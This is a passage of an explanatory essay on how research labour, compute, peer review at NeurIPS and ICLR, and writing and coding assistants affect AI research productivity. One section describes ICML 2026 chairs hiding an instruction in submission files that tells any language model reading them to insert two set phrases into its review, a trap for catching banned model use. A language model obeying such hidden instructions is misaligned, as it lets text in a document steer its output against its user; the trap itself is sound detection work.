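| Laboratory staff, lower estimate | ×2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Laboratory staff and compute, both tripling | ×3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| AI authors on arXiv since 2010–12 | ×1.34 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Computer science authors on arXiv, 2021–25 | ×1.19 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 13.5 |

A narrow count of a new field's workforce can grow far faster than a broad one, as with Intel in chips. Erdil and colleagues also warn about this problem. Here the gap between the narrow and broad counts matters more than the gap between Ho's two estimates of how fast efficiency rose.

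The argument for counting outside researchers is that the laboratories depend on their work. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a way of passing information around a network's layers that was developed for computer vision and is now used in language models. Since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories, including it lowers the estimated growth of research effort and raises the estimated returns. But most of the computer scientists on arXiv work on other things, and a method from outside may not work at the size of a frontier model. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computation to find and test, which few outsiders can afford.

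A compromise is to give outsiders less weight. Suppose 100 people work at the laboratories and 900 elsewhere, and that the laboratories' staff triples in a year while the number elsewhere grows by 10%. If everyone counts equally, the workforce grows by 29%, and a threefold rise in efficiency implies returns of 4.3. If an outsider contributes a tenth as much as an insider, the workforce grows 2.1-fold, and the same rise in efficiency implies returns of 1.5. Nobody knows the right weight, and it must have changed as the laboratories grew and published less of what they found.

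Adding computation closes most of the gap between the narrow and broad counts. If we give computer science as a whole the weights that Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI, and assume its computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, the 6.4 drops to 1.3. The weights surely don't fit a typical university department, which spends far more on people than on chips, and academic computing has grown more slowly than the total. Still, a figure of 6.4 would mean that doubling the number of researchers raises efficiency more than eightyfold, which is hard to believe as the effect of people alone. The researchers on arXiv also had more chips every year, and counting only the researchers attributes the chips' effect to them.

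### Whether staff can replace chips

Keeping the weights in these sums fixed implies a particular degree to which staff can substitute for computation. With OpenAI's weights, doubling the staff without adding chips raises effort by about 26% and eventually makes efficiency about 24% higher than it would have been. Adding both staff and chips raises efficiency much more.

Researchers can partly substitute for compute. At one extreme, a researcher can make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments, running them on small models and dropping bad ideas early. At the other, researchers must test each idea at nearly full size, so they can't make progress without chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. The two inputs can replace each other fairly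 easily when the elasticity is above 1 and are complements when it is below 1. At zero, they are used in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought so much more of it per person that its share of their spending rose. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that staff and compute are good substitutes. Their second model assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If compute becomes four times cheaper while frontier models become 20 times bigger, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories that keep spending more on experiments while the price of experiments rises faster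 than wages can't easily replace them with staff. The elasticity in this model is –0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute in every firm and every year. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second model, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also means that once they adjust for training compute, relative prices can explain little except differences in headcount, so a result near zero is not very informative. The first result is also less solid than it looks, since a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of 1.

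The assumed ratio of research compute to training compute is in doubt. It came from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of that year's research and development compute went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but with estimates this far apart, it is doubtful that anyone could tell whether it is.

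Even mild complementarity matters when one input grows much faster than the other. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, under which unlimited research labour would speed up progress by a factor of at most about 30 because compute would limit it. A reader of the post objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which should rule out strong complementarity. Davidson found this compelling for raw compute but less so for near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two results depend on the same distinction.

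Whitfill and colleagues give compute a larger role than the other studies do. Their main model leaves out staff, partly to simplify the mathematics, and in it, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of METR's time horizon. When they include staff, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. That check gives staff a weight of 0.67, which Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute. Correcting the weights would bring the result closer still to 50%, so staff growth matters even less to their forecast than they thought.

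Statistics from four companies are unlikely to settle whether researchers can substitute for compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) mentions that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves this out of its model. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial that varies both labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest that laboratories ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If the managers expected almost as much progress from doubling researchers alone as from doubling both, researchers could substitute for compute. Hiring has been useful mainly because compute grew alongside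 it if they expected almost no progress from doubling researchers alone.

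## Reviewing at NeurIPS as submissions grew

A field that grows through newcomers can run short of people able to judge the work. Before a conference or journal publishes a paper, other researchers review it, which takes time away from their own research. Reviewing therefore offsets some of the gain from the entry channel, and the conference NeurIPS has documented its reviewing unusually well.

NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) dates from 1987. It drew 1,354 people in 2010 and about 26,000 in 2025, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so a NeurIPS paper counts for about as much as an article in a leading journal does in other fields. Each submission goes to several reviewers, who score it and write an assessment. An area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, senior area chairs supervise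 the area chairs, and a few program chairs run the whole process.

### Submissions, reviewers and area chairs

NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18% a year, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning peer review, gives 30,709 for 2026, 42% more than in 2025. The 2026 count comes from RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre, not from NeurIPS.

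Submissions to other conferences are growing too. CVPR received 16,092 papers in 2026, up 24%, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that submissions to ICML more than doubled in 2026. ICLR submissions rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, and *Change the Funnel* projects more than 60,000 for 2027.

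Most of the long-run growth in submissions comes from having more authors, but submission counts overstate how much research those authors do, because they can send a rejected paper to the next conference. If every conference accepted a random quarter of its submissions, and authors resubmitted until they succeeded, a paper would on average go through four rounds and, with four reviews a round, receive 16 reviews before publication.

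The next table compares the number of submissions with the number of people available to judge them. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), and those for ICLR 2026 come from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

| | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 15,671 | 21,575 | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
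| Listed reviewers | 13,640 | 20,518 | 8,950 | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| Area chairs | 1,393 | 1,663 | 624 | 823 | – |
| Submissions per reviewer | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.2 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 14.1 | – |

Between 2024 and 2025, NeurIPS's submissions grew by 38% and its reviewers by 50%, but its area chairs by only 19%. ICLR followed the same pattern. Conferences found enough reviewers but had more trouble finding people to weigh the reviews. The 199 senior area chairs at NeurIPS 2025 had more than 100 submissions each. The fact sheet gives somewhat higher staff numbers, perhaps because it covers more than the main track. In 2026, ICLR's reviewers also fell behind, as submissions grew by 68% and listed reviewers by 18%.

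These lists include people who did little or nothing. ICLR's report on its 2026 process counted 18,054 reviewers who wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 3.9 per submission and 4.2 per active reviewer. If a careful review takes six hours, the total is about 250 researcher-years of work for one conference, or 25 hours per reviewer. Someone who did the same for three conferences a year would spend about 4% of their working time on it, so the hours alone offset only a small part of what the field gains from having more people. Bad decisions would do more harm, if growth makes them more common.

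### Experience per reviewer

Li and colleagues argue that when submissions grow because there are more authors, the number of potential reviewers grows too, and the numbers for 2024 and 2025 support this. The usual objection is that new authors are not yet good reviewers. The program chairs of NeurIPS 2025 reported that they had to recruit more self-nominated area chairs, so more area chairs were new to the job. New topics also attracted submissions before many people in the field understood them. The chairs thought both changes made reviewing noisier.

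The experience of a pool of reviewers depends on how fast the pool grows. If it grows by 18% a year and nobody leaves, 72% of its members were already in it two years earlier. If it grows by 42% a year, 50% were. People do leave, so the real shares must be lower. If a conference stopped growing, its pool would regain experience as reviewers stayed on, even if the conference were very large.

Experienced reviewers can also refuse. The organisers of the 2026 workshops invited 1,021 people to judge proposals, mostly from earlier lists of top reviewers, and 353 agreed, according to NeurIPS (2026). Workload is a likely reason. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of reviewers in a neighbouring field, found that they were under high load, and one respondent planned to turn down every request in 2026 unless the topic was fascinating.

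Training could replace some of the missing experience. For ICML 2020, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited a small group of people from outside the usual reviewer pool, selected the best and guided them through the process. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* found that senior committee members rated this group's reviews above those of the regular reviewers. The volunteers were few and probably keen, so the result doesn't show that a conference could do the same for 10,000 people.

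Researchers traditionally learn to review by writing a review for their supervisor, who corrects and submits it. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids this because the conference can't check unregistered helpers for conflicts of interest, and they can't join the discussion of the paper. These are good reasons, but the rule means that beginners learn as official reviewers, when their reviews affect decisions on real papers.

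### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split their reviewers and area chairs into two committees and sent a random tenth of the submissions to both. Neither committee knew what the other had decided. In 2021 the program chairs repeated this consistency experiment on a larger scale, by giving a random tenth of the papers a second set of reviewers and a second area chair. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

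| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In both years, a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. This is better than chance. If the 2021 committees had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers, and the second would have replaced 77% of those the first accepted.

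In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared the 2014 review scores with citations. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between a paper's score and its citation count seven years later. They also traced the rejected papers and found that those with higher scores went on to collect more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones.

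That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Accepted papers all scored well, and any correlation is harder to see across such a narrow range of scores. Citations also measure popularity as much as quality, and acceptance itself brings readers. Researchers could improve rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere, which may have weakened the correlation for that group too.

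### How noise produces these figures

Suppose the conference receives 100 papers and will accept 25. Any committee would accept the strongest five and reject the weakest 45. The other 50 are good enough to publish, but reviewers disagree about which are best, so each committee in effect picks 20 of them at random.

Any paper in the middle group then has a 40% chance of acceptance by each committee. The committees agree on accepting eight of these papers, or 16% of the group, and each accepts 12 that the other rejects. They therefore disagree on 24 of the 100 papers, and each rejects 12 of the 25 papers the other accepts, or 48%. Both figures are close to the experimental results. Agreement on three quarters of papers sounds reassuring and a change in half the accepted papers sounds alarming, but both describe the same 24 disagreements. They sound so different because most of the agreement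 is about rejections.

A fixed acceptance rate forces the committee to divide a group of papers that it can't rank. If the conference accepted only 15 papers, ten places would be left for the 50 in the middle, each with a 20% chance. A second committee would then replace eight of the 15, or 53%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded from the real data that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

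The acceptance rate has stayed near a quarter, at 24.5% in 2025. Many authors blame the size of the venue. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), which proposes rewarding reviewers with credits, argues that limited space forces chairs to reject good papers, and mentions senior area chairs who objected publicly. The 2025 program chairs replied that they had ended up comfortably below the venue's capacity and that space had played a negligible part.

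Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers should remove two thirds of that noise. If scores follow a bell curve and a quarter of papers get in, two such committees would disagree on about 18% of papers, and each would reject about 36% of the papers the other accepted. To match the disagreement NeurIPS observed, the committee's final judgement must be about half noise. Discussion may be part of the reason, since reviewers can all adopt the opinion of the most persuasive one. The 2025 chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors, then stayed critical or silent in private.

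### Whether noise rose with scale

Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, while the share of accepted papers that would change if the review were repeated moved from 49% to 51%. Disagreement between the committees fell slightly, from 25.9% to 23.0%, but the second figure counts all withdrawn papers as agreements. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers in 2021, presumably in most cases after seeing poor reviews. Without these, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. The experiments therefore show no clear upward trend in disagreement.

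The experiments could also easily have missed a moderate decline in the quality of reviewing. With only 166 papers in 2014, chance alone could move the difference between the two years by about seven percentage points in either direction. In the example of 100 papers, suppose less experienced reviewers could rule out only 15 weak papers instead of 45. The middle group would grow to 80, a second committee would replace 60% of the accepted papers, and disagreement would rise from 24% to 30%. Reviewing would be seriously worse, but the six-point rise would be within the range of chance.

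The timing of the second experiment may also have made the conference's reviewing look better. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 9,122 in 2021, so the experiment took place in a year without growth, when the chairs had less need to recruit beginners. Submissions have more than tripled since then, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at the present size. The 2025 chairs, who had no second committee to test their views, believed that growth had added noise but thought their decisions were, on balance, consistent with earlier standards.

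Some of the noise they described has little to do with inexperience. Reviewers' bids for the papers they wanted to read had helped match papers with experts. But groups of authors had colluded to review each other's work, and some people had set up fake reviewer accounts, so in 2025 the chairs relied less on bids and more on automatic matching. This made cheating harder but some matches worse. Collusion is easier to hide among 20,000 reviewers than among a few hundred who know one another, so the problem comes with growth, and training newcomers would not remove it.

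### Making authors review

Conferences have responded by making reviewing a condition of submitting. Under reciprocal reviewing rules at ICML 2026 and ICLR 2027, one of a submission's authors must serve as a reviewer. At ICLR 2027, each author may appear on at most one paper that has no eligible reviewer, so a professor with eight submissions needs at least seven of them to have a co-author who is qualified and willing to review.

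*Change the Funnel* cites ICLR's own count that about a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 came without a reciprocal reviewer. At 3.9 reviews per paper, those submissions needed about 15,000 reviews from other people.

Reciprocal reviewing works best when a field grows because new researchers join, as the imaginary field of 100 researchers showed. If the same authors each write more papers, it can only divide the extra work more fairly. Some people are already the designated reviewer for several papers. At ICML 2026, 398 reciprocal reviewers who broke a rule about AI use had 497 submissions between them. *Change the Funnel* goes further and proposes that every submission name an author to review in return. This would tie the number of reviews to the number of papers, but wouldn't give busy authors more time to do them.

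NeurIPS uses penalties to enforce reviewing duties. Since 2025, authors who are late with their own reviews can't see the reviews of their papers until they finish, and neither can their co-authors. The program chairs can also reject the papers of anyone who reviews with gross negligence, a penalty that affected 11 papers in 2025. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) extends both penalties to area chairs. It also requires them to write a first summary before the authors respond, so that authors know which criticisms matter. The summaries should improve decisions, but they add work for area chairs, the group in shortest supply.

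Rejecting a paper because one author was negligent punishes students for a professor's behaviour, or a professor for a student's. The policy probably works because co-authors therefore have a strong incentive to remind each other. It also encourages reviewers to meet deadlines more than to think hard, because a dull review submitted on time is hard to call negligent.

arXiv does not review papers, but it has a related problem with moderating them, and in January 2026 it changed who may post. Authors now get automatic approval only if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in the relevant part of arXiv. Others need a personal endorsement. Li and colleagues point out that most people who are new to computer science on arXiv have already published elsewhere, so the rule treats many experienced researchers as beginners. An experienced chemist posting her first machine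 learning paper now needs someone to vouch for her, and so does a hobbyist from a Discord server.

The endorsement rule may still have little effect on entry. About nine in ten newcomers already write their first computer science paper with an established co-author, who can usually post it, and after that the newcomer has an earlier paper on record. The rule falls hardest on newcomers who know nobody in the field, who were already the least likely to publish again. A reciprocal reviewing rule adds reviewers as the field grows, whereas an endorsement rule reduces the need for moderators by slowing that growth, and it doesn't separate promising outsiders from careless ones.

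### Reviews by language model

Reviewers with too many papers to read can now ask a language model to review them. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at several AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2023 and ICLR 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers less likely to respond to author rebuttals, which is consistent with overload being part of the cause.

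According to the survey of software engineers, 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were very likely AI-generated. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, made that estimate, and detectors make mistakes. The estimate also doesn't measure how much the reviewer contributed. For example, a reviewer may have read the paper carefully, written notes in Chinese and asked a model to translate them into English.

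*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of evidence, collected at ICML 2026. Reviewers worked under one of two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the ban. The program chairs then hid an instruction in the file of every submission. Human readers would not see it, but it told any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The chairs drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and somebody checked every flagged review by hand.

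The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. The chairs deleted the reviews and rejected the 497 papers of the reciprocal reviewers among them, about 2% of all submissions. That implies roughly 25,000 submissions, which fits the report that submissions to ICML had more than doubled.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but the rate was higher among reviewers under the ban, the only ones who could break it. The trap also missed some violations, because news of the method became public early in the review period, most models followed the hidden instruction only about 80% of the time or a little more, and anyone who rewrote the model's text could lose the phrases. Agarwal and colleagues say that they may have caught only the most careless cases, and that a flagged review is not necessarily a bad one.

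NeurIPS (2026) set out to test whether AI help makes reviews better. In its experiment, volunteers review each paper under one of three randomly chosen conditions: without help, with a language model they can question freely, or with a model and more structured guidance. Random assignment avoids the problem that people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't.

Agreement between reviewers would be a poor measure of success in such a test. In the example of 100 papers, if both committees let the same model rank the 50 papers in the middle, they would choose the same 20. A consistency experiment would then find perfect agreement, even if the model's preferences had nothing to do with quality. With human reviewers, a good but unfashionable paper that fails at one conference has a fair chance at the next, but if every conference used the same model, it would be rejected every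 time.

A model that could judge papers would reduce the work of reviewing, but it would also arrive with tools for writing more papers. Program chairs already have to consider this. In 2026, the organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track asked for evidence that people had done substantial work on each of 123 submissions, according to NeurIPS (2026).

### Crowding and progress

Bad decisions at conferences need not slow research much, because authors can post rejected papers on arXiv. Howard's students used super-convergence even though no academic venue had accepted the paper describing it. But readers are short of time too, and Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that a field can stagnate when too many papers appear each year.

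"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" argues that reviewers and readers who have more papers than they can study save time by judging each new one by how it relates to work they already know. Authors respond by presenting their ideas as additions to famous papers, even when the ideas are more original than that. The paper also argues that so many new ideas compete for attention that none gains enough followers to challenge the established ones.

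Chu and Evans studied about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%. In large fields, the list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper had less chance of ever joining it. Those that did join usually rose quickly. New papers were also less disruptive, by a measure based on whether later work cites a paper without also citing the older papers it built on.

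Citations are an imperfect guide to progress. If every paper that trains a network cites the framework it used, citations become more concentrated even when nobody is ignoring new ideas. Longer reference lists make papers look less disruptive, because later authors are more likely to cite the older work as well. Fields also tend to grow as they age, so some apparent crowding may occur because a field's main discoveries have already been made.

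Machine learning doesn't fit the theory neatly. Chu and Evans's data end in 2014, before most of the field's growth. Since then, the field has replaced its standard methods at least once, moving from LSTMs to transformers while the number of AI authors on arXiv grew by about a third a year. But the transformer came from Google and caught on very quickly, which fits the prediction that in a crowded field a paper succeeds at once or not at all. A single famous success also can't show how many other ideas went unread.

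The theory concerns the number of papers, so it applies to both channels, but not equally. Suppose each researcher in the imaginary field has time to read 100 papers a year. Before the tool, 100 researchers write 200 papers a year, so a typical paper gets 50 readers and each person reads half of the new papers. If the number of researchers doubles, a typical paper still gets 50 readers, but if the same researchers write twice as much, it gets 25. In both cases each person reads only a quarter of the new papers. Entry therefore preserves the chance that somebody notices a good idea, but reduces the share of the literature that everyone has in common. Crowding through entry should hurt most where progress depends on many people taking up the same new idea at once.

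One could test for crowding by repeating Chu and Evans's analysis on arXiv's machine learning categories since 2014. Computer vision grew enormously while learning theory stayed much smaller, and both had access to the same search engines, preprints and conferences. If the list of most cited papers now changes more slowly in vision than in theory, after allowing for citations to software and datasets, crowding would be a plausible reason. If it changes faster, the newcomers probably introduced or noticed more ideas than the extra papers caused readers to miss.

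## Writing and coding assistants since 2022

Authors began using language models to draft papers and write code at about the same time as reviewers began using them. GitHub released Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. These assistants mainly save time for people who already write papers and programs, so their first effect is to make existing researchers faster. Writing and coding are only part of a research project, so how much finished research the assistants add depends on how much time the other stages take.

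The 41.3% rise in output among continuing computer science authors from 2021 to 2025 is consistent with a large effect from these tools, but it includes people who never used a language model. Estimating the effect requires knowing who used the tools, and few researchers disclose that.

### Papers per author after ChatGPT

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, inferred researchers' use of language models from the text of their abstracts. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, including 1.2 million from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN (mostly social science and law) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the original and rewritten versions. They counted a later abstract as assisted if its words resembled the rewritten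 ones closely enough, and a researcher as an adopter from the month of their first assisted abstract. The study excludes the core AI subjects, to keep the boom in AI research from looking like an effect of the tools, so it provides little direct evidence about deep learning.

Compared with similar researchers who showed no sign of using a model, adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to guess which researchers probably write in a second language, and the gains were largest for that group. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43.0% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two servers. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. One would expect this pattern if the models saved time on writing English.

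### Dating the first use

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that the method would find a gain even if language models did nothing. Suppose a researcher who never uses a model posts one paper a month on average, with some months busier than others by chance, and the detector wrongly flags one paper in five. The method treats the month of her first flagged paper as the month she adopted a model. The month before can't contain a flagged paper, and busy months are more likely to contain one, so it tends to be quiet, with an average of 0.8 papers. Later months have no such restriction and average one paper, so the method finds a 25% rise although her habits never changed.

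In general, if the detector flags a share p of papers at random and monthly output follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of random events), the false gain is

1/(1 − p) − 1

which depends only on p. Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output had no trend. Dating adoption by the first flag produced a statistically significant gain in 99.8% of the later months they tested, against 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random.

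They then rebuilt the arXiv analysis with real papers. Their version of the detector gave an average gain of 0.36 in log terms, or 43%. When they instead flagged every abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", the gain was 0.37. Random flags gave 0.30, and running the detector on a period before ChatGPT gave 0.11. They claim only that this design can't detect an effect of language models, not that there is none.

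Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the bias is real, but dispute its size. The criticism was based on randomly flagging 10% to 30% of papers, whereas their detector flagged 14.7% at a loose threshold and 5.4% at a strict one. By the formula above, the detector's rates produce false gains of about 17% and 6%. Kusumegi and colleagues reran the comparison with random flags at these rates, and tried designs that don't depend on the quiet month before adoption.

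| Estimate | Gain in papers |
|---|---|
| Original study, arXiv | 36.2% |
| Gain beyond random flags, loose threshold | 13% |
| Gain beyond random flags, strict threshold | 20% |
| Early 2024 against early 2022, people flagged in 2023 | 17.3% (loose), 25.1% (strict) |
| Against people who had no flagged paper yet | 7% |

The 7% is probably too low, because some people in the comparison group took up language models later and would have gained too. The comparison of 2022 with 2024 may overstate the gain, because it has no control group. Everyone with a flagged paper in 2023 published that year, which favors people whose careers are taking off, and they publish more each year anyway. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed no gain, which is reassuring, but the detector flagged fewer papers in those years and so selected less strongly for such people.

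None of the new designs accounts for people choosing when to start using a model. A researcher with three nearly finished projects has a good reason to try ChatGPT that month. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that any of their estimates are causal, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which reviews the dispute, concludes that nobody has established how much of the link is causal.

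*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which access to ChatGPT cut the time needed for professional writing tasks by 40%. If writing is a share s of the work on a paper, the same saving lets a researcher finish 1/(1 − 0.4s) times as many papers. A gain of 36% would require writing to be two thirds of the work, while a gain of 7% would require only a sixth. Models also help with coding and finding literature, and may save more time for people writing in a second language. Even so, the lower estimates in the table seem more plausible for the average researcher.

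### Fluent prose as a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at which preprints a journal or conference had published by June 2024, since more preprints do not necessarily mean more finished research. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch score, which depends on sentence length and syllables per word. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of a language model, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so it holds in deep learning too.

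One explanation is that complex prose used to take skill and care, which authors probably also put into their research, whereas a model can produce it without either. Among assisted papers, the score may mostly measure how much of the text an author left to the model. The reversal comes from comparing papers within each group, so it doesn't show that assisted papers are worse on average. It does show that reviewers who once used polished writing as a shortcut now have to read the methods. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will fall back on the reputation of the author or the university, which would hurt the outsiders whom the tools helped to write.

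### Working alone

If a language model can do part of a co-author's work, some researchers should no longer need a co-author. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, tested this on over 300 million works in 26 fields in OpenAlex. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades. After ChatGPT's release, the decline slowed or reversed in 23 fields, and the share began to rise in 11 of them. The change was large in computer science, mathematics and psychology, and close to zero in chemistry and physics, where a language model can't run the instruments.

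Solo papers also moved towards computational topics. People who wrote alone after 2022 stayed close to the subjects of their earlier joint work but covered a range of topics about 23% narrower than people who wrote with others. Matsui takes this as a sign that people were using models for the coding, data handling and statistics that co-authors used to do.

The rebound in solo authorship is hard to tie to ChatGPT's release, because authors had written most of the journal articles published in early 2023 before then, and the pandemic had recently disrupted collaboration. Among journals and conferences that the catalogue covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, the decline of solo authorship slowed sharply but did not reverse. The rebound is largest in preprints, perhaps because preprints appear sooner or because people are posting low-effort papers made largely by a model. Matsui did not measure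 the papers' quality and does not claim that language models caused the change.

Working alone changes how growth is divided between the number of authors and output per author. Suppose two people write two joint papers a year, so each has a fractional output of one. If one of them starts writing both papers with a model and the other stops publishing, the number of authors halves and output per author doubles. By the usual accounting, the speed channel has grown and the entry channel has shrunk, even though the number of papers hasn't changed.

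### More papers on fewer topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, studied AI as a research method in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and found 310,957 among 41.3 million. The AI used in these papers ranged from the simple classifiers of the 1980s to recent language models. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

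The threefold gap is a much less reliable measure of the tool's effect than Kusumegi's figures, because it compares different people. It may also have a version of the bias that Renault and colleagues describe. If 2% of papers used AI at random, someone with two papers would have a 4% chance of having used it at least once, and someone with 20 would have a 33% chance. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage persists among researchers with similar early careers, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule out differences in funding or ambition.

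They also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of it than samples of other papers. Later papers that built on an AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less. AI users seem to gather where data are plentiful, regardless of how important the subject is. Because AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, the sciences as a whole had hardly narrowed yet.

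Kusumegi and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern. Researchers who adopted language models were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were slightly more recent and no more famous. The two results are compatible, since a model can help a chemist find an obscure book about a problem she chose for its large dataset. Individual researchers gain from both the book and the dataset, but when many papers address the same well-documented problem, the duplication effect returns and each extra paper adds less to the field.

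### Code that nobody ships

The gap between intermediate and finished output is easier to see in programming, because software developers record each stage of their work. They save changes to a program as commits, bundle changes into pull requests for colleagues to review, and publish versions for users as releases.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. When developers were compared with colleagues in the same months, the gain associated with their own use of AI was smaller, at 1.46 times. This gain began at about 12% and grew as developers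 gained experience with the tools. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target for pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. They treat the case as an upper bound because the company was keen on AI and set no limit on spending. The cost of Claude Code, the main tool, rose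 from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

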